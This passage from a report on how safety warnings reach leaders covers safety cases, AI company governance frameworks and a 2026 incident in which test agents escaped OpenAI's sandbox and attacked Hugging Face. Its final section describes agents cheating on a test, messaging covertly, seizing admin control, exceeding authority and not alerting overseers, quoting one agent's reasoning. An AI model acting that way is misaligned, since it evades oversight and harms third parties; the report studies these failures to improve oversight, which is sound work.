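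They also left on record an assumption they had abandoned, that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI agent. They withdrew it because no measurement could have shown it to be wrong, and designed new checks that don't rely on a reviewer outsmarting the agent. They then cancelled four defeaters, or objections, to the old assumption. A later reader can see this reasoning and dispute it. For example, one cancelled defeater was that the agent would write more code than reviewers could read. That problem is solved only if automatic checks cover every change, and RobotCorp had not built those checks yet.

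A safety case that lists 18 defeaters looks worse than one that lists none. A company that searches hard for problems will therefore be at a disadvantage unless regulators treat an empty list as a reason for suspicion.

Another correction is to separate the argument that the system is safe from the argument that the evidence can be trusted, which safety engineers call a confidence argument. For a boiler, the safety argument might be that the relief valve opens before the pressure becomes dangerous. The confidence argument would cover how many valves the engineers tested, whether the gauge was accurate and whether anyone tried the valves in frost. A reader who distrusts the tests can then look in the confidence argument for doubts about the gauge, which could otherwise end up in a footnote deep in the document.

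Someone should be responsible for each remaining doubt. Haddon-Cave recommended a single risk register behind each aircraft's safety case. A useful entry for H73 would have recorded that fuel could reach a hot duct in a bay with no fire suppression, that nobody had assessed the likelihood, and that a named officer had to decide by a given date whether the fleet could keep flying. Such an entry makes it harder to leave a hazard open indefinitely. However, the officer could still sign it off without reading it, and the Nimrod's safety case already had plenty of signatures.

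### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combined several of these corrections in a method called Assurance 2.0. Writers build the safety case from claims, arguments and evidence, using only a few kinds of argument. They can split a claim into parts, define a vague term precisely, or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another. Every step needs a side-claim explaining why it is legitimate.

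Side-claims are useful because an argument's weaknesses are often in the steps between its claims. Suppose testers find that an AI agent can't sneak bad code past reviewers in a simulated company, and conclude that it can't do so in the real one. This step is a substitution, and its side-claim is that the simulation resembles the real company closely enough. Assurance 2.0 gives that assumption its own place in the diagram, where a critic can attach a defeater to it, whereas an ordinary report might leave it out.

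Reviewers then check whether the conclusion would follow if all the side-claims and evidence were sound, search for defeaters, and finally consider whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

They also weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a harmless agent passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous agent that hides its abilities passes 80% of the time. After a pass, someone who began with even odds should be only about 54% confident that the agent is harmless (0.95/(0.95 + 0.80)). If the dangerous agent passed only 5% of the time, a pass would justify 95% confidence. A safety case that reports "passed" without estimating how often a dangerous agent would pass leaves out most of what the reader needs.

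The method is limited because writers can only record the doubts that occur to them. Barrett and colleagues partly address this by comparing a case with knowledge from other fields. When they compared RobotCorp's case with British guidance on employees who betray their employers, they noticed that the case had ignored the possibility that an AI agent might manipulate staff.

### What the decision-maker must be able to say

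QinetiQ hadn't read the reports, so even an excellent safety case would not have helped it. Barrett, Bloomfield and their colleagues therefore want the decision-maker to write a short safety case about their own understanding, called a personal understanding statement. Its main claim, which the decision-maker has to support, is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D".

The statement covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and the reason for facing this decision instead of another. If a director fully understands why an AI coding agent is safe enough but has never asked whether training the programmers would have brought the same benefit, the statement fails, however good the rest of it is.

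The statement also records where decision-makers defer to experts and what they don't understand. In the RobotCorp trial, one team member did not understand the AI model's internal architecture but thought the decision didn't depend on it, so no action was necessary. Another did not know where the company's target for acceptable risk came from, which mattered to the decision. When a gap in understanding matters to the decision, decision-makers can close it, defer to someone for a stated reason, or decline to decide.

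Barrett and colleagues suggest ways to test the statement. An expert might plant errors in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker finds them, or change a fact and ask the decision-maker which claims become weaker. The decision-maker might also explain the argument to a colleague, who must then restate it correctly. Such a test could have exposed anyone who approved the Nimrod's safety case without opening it.

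Deference is the weakest part of the scheme. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each could honestly say they trusted a competent person, and uncertainty could still disappear at every step. Barrett and colleagues leave open how such a chain could be justified. Marking the tests is also a problem, because a safety engineer who has to tell the chief executive that she failed is giving bad news to someone with power over his career.

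### The two trials

The RobotCorp trial lasted 12 weeks. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the experts who wrote the safety case and the executives who had to rely on it. They began by asking whether RobotCorp could use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model throughout the company, and soon found objections they couldn't answer.

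The team narrowed the plan to the product developers and added physical limits on the robots and more checks on the code. The executives would now decide only whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence. The safety case's main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one injury, or a loss above $10 million. The team allotted half of this risk to harm involving human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, so scheming was allowed 1 in 40,000. They recorded as an open defeater that nobody had derived the 1 in 10,000 figure.

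The other trial was a sketch on paper. The team laid out the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a safety case in reverse, with catastrophe as its main claim. They divided that claim into four parts: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that there would be no recovering from the first failure. They noticed that the book's recommendation, an international treaty against building superintelligence, needs two more claims, which the book argues far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now.

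Barrett and colleagues consider the method a success because the analysis kept changing the plan. That is encouraging, but they had helped to invent the method and had no comparison group, so an ordinary review by four capable people might have found the same problems. The personal statements got less of a trial because, as the team acknowledges, nobody took the tests it wrote for all four subjects. The oversight argument seemed so complete that it made one team member wary, since a good argument can "produce the feeling of understanding faster than the understanding actually arrives".

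### How a one-sentence summary loses two doubts

Most executives will read a summary of the safety case, so the summary has to include the doubts too. RobotCorp's safety case includes the claim that the company's checks will prevent or catch harmful code from the agent before it enters a product. Barrett and colleagues recorded these three defeaters, among others, and the evidence RobotCorp would need to gather about each.

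| Doubt | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The automatic tools may all miss the same faults | A measure of how far their misses overlap |
| The check for attacks spread over several changes has no track record | A test with planted attacks, each spread over two to five changes |
| Harmful code found after it has entered a product stays there until someone removes it | A drill in which staff set off a real alarm and time the response |

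A busy manager might summarise the position like this:

> Several independent tools check the agent's code before it enters our products, and we will calibrate one new check during the rollout.

The manager kept only one of the three doubts, the missing track record, and presented it as something to calibrate. It is also the doubt that sounds most like routine work. The sentence omits the other two and implies that they never existed. "Independent" assumes that the tools miss different faults, which nobody has measured, and "before it enters our products" leaves out the possibility that some problems may come to light afterwards.

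If tools miss the same faults, many more faults could get past all of them. Suppose RobotCorp has three tools and each misses 10% of planted faults. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if none of the tools can detect a particular 5% of faults, at least 5% get through, which is at least 50 times as many. Each tool still misses 10% of faults in both cases, so three separate test reports would not show the difference.

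With the same invented figures, a better summary would be:

> We do not know how much harmful code our checks would miss. Each of the three tools misses about 10% of planted faults, and if they miss the same ones, using all three barely helps. The check for attacks spread over several changes is too new to have a track record. We have not measured how long it takes to remove harmful code found after it has entered a product. I recommend paying for tests of all three problems now, and keeping the agent's code out of our products until the head of product development has seen the results and decided whether to allow it.

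The long version takes less than a minute to read, and it leads the executives toward paying for tests instead of approving the rollout that the short version encourages.

A summary can't and shouldn't include all 18 defeaters. For each one, the manager can ask whether the executives would decide differently if it turned out to be right. One defeater was that the safety case never properly defined "basic situational awareness". The manager could safely leave that out, because the team planned to delete the part of the argument that used the term.

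### False assurance about AI

AI developers are starting to write safety cases under conditions that make these problems worse. Feakins and colleagues warn that developers could end up with "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what the company has already decided. One published example places test results directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them. A reader can question the results but can't see why they were supposed to support such a broad claim.

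Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Who is right about a particular company may depend on when it starts writing its safety case. A company that starts in the week before a launch can do little except defend a design that it could have changed if it had started during the design stage.

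A safety case may also leave out whole categories of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company that has identified only a few hazards can still truthfully say that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. The paper also warns that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management. It leaves out communication and reporting to keep its scope manageable, although information about the Nimrod's open hazards was lost at that stage.

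AI systems can now also help write safety cases. Barrett and colleagues worry that this could produce polished safety cases that nobody understands, and that an agent could influence the assessment of its own safety. In RobotCorp's safety case, nothing the coding agent wrote could count as evidence until someone had independently confirmed it. Only a company policy kept the agent away from the safety case itself, so the team recorded that as another defeater.

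There is some evidence that an AI safety case can reveal its weaknesses. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming in the company's internal use. It listed some unresolved defeaters, and outside reviewers found more. The RobotCorp team could therefore see that the argument relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model, and that it gave no figure for "severe harm". The reviewers had taken the term to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The team decided not to rely on the argument and designed their own controls. But they were specialists who had 12 weeks, and their leader had already led a published review of the same safety case.

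## How are test results supposed to reach the leaders of AI companies?

The big AI companies publish rules for turning test results into decisions. These documents, usually called safety frameworks, explain when the company tests a model, who reviews the results and who can approve a release. OpenAI describes its process in some detail, so this section uses it as the example.

### OpenAI's route from test to decision

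OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. A model that makes an existing danger significantly worse reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that creates a new kind of danger reaches the "Critical" threshold and needs safeguards even during development.

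Before a release, staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. It should also mention "any notable limitations" of this information.

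If the invented company had used this form, the monitor's 8% miss rate and the trouble with split commands would both have had an obvious place in it. But somebody still has to judge which limitations are notable, and the framework doesn't say which team writes either report. The most likely one is OpenAI's preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

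The Safety Advisory Group recommends a release if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Doubt therefore counts against a release, as Lund said it normally did at Thiokol. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document that addresses Californian and European law, similarly says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI also commits there to writing down why it accepts a model's remaining risk and, in what would be close to a list of defeaters, the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

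However, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. He can overrule the group or decide without it, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends ending the leadership's power to override the group. This would help less than it seems to, because a chief executive who could not overrule the members could still replace them within a year. There is also a fair argument for leaving the decision with one person, who can't later say a committee made it. A more modest reform would automatically send every rejected recommendation to the board, with the group's reasons. OpenAI has to document those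 reasons, but its Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to send them on.

Employees can help correct some omissions. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so a tester might notice that her finding was left out. They can also report suspected violations of the framework.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. By August 2026, it had determined that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. A company that writes this specification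 while holding back a valuable model has a strong reason to set requirements that the model can meet.

OpenAI has also begun to argue for reviews at earlier stages. In September 2026, it wrote that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, it described a safety review before each stage, from research to internal use to public release. Earlier reviews matter because a model can do damage inside the company, or escape from it, before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

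### What OpenAI's board hears

At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is the last to receive test results. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from the company's leaders. The full board can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee and the board can delay a release.

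The committee depends on the people it supervises to tell it when to use these powers. Directors could protect themselves by always reading what the Safeguards Report says about limitations, even if the briefing mentions none.

OpenAI has firmer rules for telling directors about changes to its Frontier Governance Framework than about test results. Any material update must go to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for following the EU's code of practice. OpenAI must also publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Neither framework sets a similar deadline for telling directors about a bad test result.

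OpenAI's directors have complained before about what they weren't told. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not have judged how well those processes worked from the information they received.

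Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, but concluded that his conduct did not require his removal and that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products.

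These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Directors can stop trusting a chief executive without believing that any particular product is dangerous, so WilmerHale's conclusion about their motive doesn't show whether they got accurate information about safety processes. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers found on that point. The argument about ChatGPT also shows how hard it is to write a rule about what a board should be told, since someone at OpenAI could honestly have thought that a new way to use an old model was too minor to mention.

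OpenAI then appointed more directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and, in May 2024, created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team*, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

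California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025 and said he had secured concessions to ensure it would prioritise safety. About a year later he sued the company, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company spokesman replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case goes to trial, the court may learn more about what OpenAI's directors knew than it could from the company's frameworks.

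### A bad result that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, but the planned release date and the details of the model's behaviour come from the press.

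If the reports are right, somebody ran a test that could produce an unwelcome result, and the result reached a person who understood it and could stop the release. Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders will act on bad news than anything written in a framework.

The result was probably easier to pass on because it concerned the model as a whole, whereas the invented company's tester had found a gap in one safeguard among several. OpenAI had also spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their authority, so nobody had to explain to its leaders why this was dangerous. A year earlier, the same result might have looked like an ordinary bug to fix after the launch.

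Outsiders also can't tell from the decision whether the result went through the Safety Advisory Group or by a shorter route, such as a researcher phoning an executive. Nor can they tell how often other results fail to reach the company's leaders. Newspapers may report a warning that stops a release, but usually not one that a team leader files away, unless there is an accident.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

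Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together made the final decision on whether to approve a model. If they approved a model that needed a full assessment, they had to send their decision, the assessment and any feedback from experts to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose a majority of the board.

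In one respect, this was a better route for a warning than OpenAI's, because directors and trustees received the original assessment without having to ask for it. But the decision did not require their approval, so they would have had to notice a problem themselves and object.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every few months. Each report assesses the risk from the company's models together with the protections against that risk. Covering the whole company in a single report makes it easier to spot a weakness that several models share, but the assessment can become outdated if nobody revises it when a more capable model appears between reports.

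The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want the old promise back. When a company has promised to stop if a test gives a certain result, the person who reports that result is only applying a rule. Without such a promise, she has to persuade somebody to stop who may not want to.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework listed three internal councils that might review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability, but it joined them with "and/or", leaving open which of them would do so. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement. A tester there can expect someone to examine her result but may not know whether that person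 has the power to act on it.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior managers made the final decision after hearing from researchers inside and outside the company. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, but the Future of Life Institute says the new one still needs a way to audit whether Meta follows it. The Institute also thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Morrison and Milliken would expect other employees to notice this.

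### Grades for documents

Two groups have tried to rate these arrangements. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop these practices.

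The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight, was only 20%. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This was the largest such gap in the study, which is fairly encouraging because companies could close much of it by copying their competitors.

The companies scored lowest on having people who could report bad news to top leaders without depending on the managers responsible for a model. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The researchers also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and don't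 make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on a wider range of subjects. These are the results for the four companies discussed here.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | One change the reviewers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | Restore the promise to pause |
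| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Stop leaders overriding the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Make clear who has authority to decide |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | Set up audits of the framework |

Both groups ranked Anthropic first, but they relied on many of the same published documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had observed the companies directly. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. So a company could gain points for appointing a risk officer whom nobody listens to, while one whose chief executive insists on reading the original test results would gain nothing for this if it was not in the company's framework.

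The Institute looks somewhat more at what companies do. Its risk assessment grades depend on the tests companies have run, and it also considers safety incidents. But it still gets most of its information from what companies publish and from their answers to a questionnaire. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave OpenAI the best score for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI had tested its models broadly and worked with outside testers. The Hugging Face break-in happened the following month, during one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, so the reviewers had hardly called it safe, but readers would have learned little from the ranking about whether its test environment could contain its agents.

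### An auditor who reports to the board

Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could do the same. At the invented company, such an auditor could have read the tester's notes and told the directors that the monitor missed half of all split commands, without needing the team leader or the head of safety to pass anything on.

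The company would have to decide what its auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of how people make decisions about it.

| What the auditors examine | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do filters block harmful answers under attack? | Fast | High | High |
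| Surrounding systems | Do the logs and alarms work in practice? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Do serious concerns reach someone who can act? | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three | Does a known gap in the filters appear in the board's papers? | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a real company might find a governance audit expensive if its records were disorganised. Still, a governance audit is probably the best place to start for anyone worried about lost warnings. An auditor could pick 20 test results, follow each from the tester to the final decision, and note what information was lost along the way. The Rogers Commission did something similar for Challenger, but only after the accident. A governance audit alone would miss other problems, however. For example, an auditor might confirm that every report had arrived on time without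 noticing that the tests contained only easy cases.

How often audits should take place depends on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a company would release three models between annual audits, and conclusions about the first might not apply to the third. Lines of authority change more slowly, so auditing them once a year could be enough, with an extra audit after a reorganisation.

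The company also has to choose who does the work. Its own employees know the organisation and create fewer opportunities for leaks, but an outside firm looks more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in specialists and gives them only as much access as they need. The most sensitive material could stay in a closed computing environment, or the specialists could have access for a limited time.

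Auditors with little access will mostly find out whether the paperwork is in order. From policies and organisation charts, they would have learned what the invented company intended to do. They would have needed the test results to learn about the split commands, and they might have found out through interviews why nobody mentioned the problem.

The benefit of an audit can be roughly estimated from the earlier relay example, in which a warning had a 33% chance of getting through five handovers. Suppose the auditors examine one in five test results and accurately report 90% of the serious problems they see. They would then deliver a particular warning 18% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one delivers the warning is 1 − 0.67 × 0.82, or about 45%. If the auditors examine half of the results, this rises to about 63%. These figures slightly overstate the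 audit's benefit, because some warnings would reach the board only after the release they concerned.

Gomez and colleagues also report concerns from Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI companies. He thought audits could slow releases, that few people have the necessary expertise, and that auditors might struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar problem with independence, because its members are chosen by the executives they advise. A board that wants to hear bad news from its auditor should make sure that only the board can dismiss her or cut her budget.

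## Where did warnings stop before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents left the sandbox where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's safety framework sets out what should happen when a test shows that a model is dangerous, but in this case the test itself caused the damage. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways more than six weeks before the break-in.

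Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, while it was still reviewing its own response. OpenAI has an interest in how the report makes it look. But it also admits several missed chances in the report, which it had little reason to invent.

### What staff saw between May and July

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to see the most its models could do. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Others ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and these carried out most of the attack. The agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack a company.

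The behaviour first appeared in training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal system: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the system became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

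On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. On-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared system to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the system the day before, which the responders apparently missed.

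Late on 4 July, the agents used the system so heavily that it failed. Responders investigated the next day and discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the system offline, built a replacement and blocked the routes they knew about. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, Greenwich time, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

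| Date | What people saw | How far the warning got | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | About six weeks |
| 27 June | Agents exchanging messages and moving through the network | On-call responders, who let the test continue | Two weeks |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the shared system | Incident responders, whose leaders missed what the messages meant | Six days |

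On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and about five and a half hours later the responders began stopping ExploitGym. On 20 July, they found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face, which OpenAI announced on 21 July.

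According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but OpenAI's report credits its own alert of 19 July. The accounts are partly compatible, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and the company confirmed the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face from any of its alarms while the attack was happening.

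### Where the warnings stopped

The late-May warning is the hardest to trace, and it may have been the most valuable. The agents that built the second message board had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. If somebody had closed the route in May, the model might have learned less of this behaviour. By July, when OpenAI was blocking routes, the model had already learned to look for others.

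The responders on 27 June correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and seem to have concluded from this that the activity was harmless. They had some reason to, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, and nobody could run the test if staff stopped it at every sign of an attack. But they had also seen agents exchanging messages and moving through the network, which the test was not meant to involve.

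They may have been the wrong people to make that choice, as the invented company's team leader was when he closed the entry on the 8% miss rate. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can decide to pause a test, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

The best-documented place where warnings stopped was between the on-call responders and their leaders. The responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July its existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps the two alerts ended up in separate files, or somebody summarised the second as a compromised server. Either would be an ordinary case of structural secrecy or uncertainty absorption, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

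The leaders' response was sensible if they thought they were dealing with a compromised server. They had it rebuilt, revoked the agents' access and told the software's developer about the flaw. But the company was about to run similar agents again, and these steps do much less to stop agents from working together to find another hole and get around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who reads about the events of 5 July will want to know how the agents got in, but before restarting the tests OpenAI also needed to know why they tried, which is a question for a researcher who studies model behaviour.

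### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Knowing what else the responders were dealing with would help decide between these descriptions. The decision of 27 June would be understandable if they had handled 300 alerts from hacking tests that summer and 299 were harmless, but it would look careless if they had handled only three. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. It does call this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so the staff had no precedent. It would be unfair to expect a responder in June to foresee that hundreds of agents would break into Hugging Face.

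But the responders only needed to notice that a barrier had failed and that nobody knew what would happen next, not predict anything so specific. In May, this was one odd finding among possibly many. By 5 July, they knew that agents in a test with safeguards switched off had taken over a system meant to limit their access. Waiting a week to find out why would have delayed some test results. The decision to resume on 7 July is therefore the hardest to defend, even without hindsight about Hugging Face.

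### The employees' emails

Other warnings went directly to senior executives, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman from 29 September 2026. Months before the attack, two employees emailed the executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security measures.

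The employees are unnamed because they had no permission to speak publicly. Reporters saw messages from the exchange, which are better evidence than memory, but readers have only a paraphrase of the executives' answer. The New York Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes any report of a security problem seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

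OpenAI has conceded much of the employees' complaint about monitoring, which makes it easier to believe. According to the company's August report, its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding agents used inside the company rather than on research. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important. The claim that executives put the release date first has less support. The executives might have thought the sandbox was strong enough, and a short paraphrase might not show that.

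If the newspaper's account is right, this failure differed from the one on 27 June because a written warning reached people who could act on it, and they rejected it. Faster reporting would have made no difference. It might have helped to require the executives to record what could go wrong without the monitoring and who was accepting that risk. A director or auditor could then have questioned their reasoning before the attack.

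OpenAI staff had taken other security concerns to senior leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Those concerns were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they don't show that the board knew about the lack of monitoring in tests. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

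Outside researchers also had trouble getting warnings through to OpenAI. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, but a researcher without friends there might have given up. Another group, Hacktron, found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, and Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to prove the point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the group $6,500.

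California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on the state's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

### Why didn't the agents tell anyone?

The agents themselves could have warned OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI gave limited access, studied roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and that the reviewers found none that did.

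Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking real companies was not part of the task. One wrote that such an attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The task may well have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators say that some of its tasks may be, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could not pass honestly, and whose training had rewarded it for passing, had little to gain from reporting the cheating.

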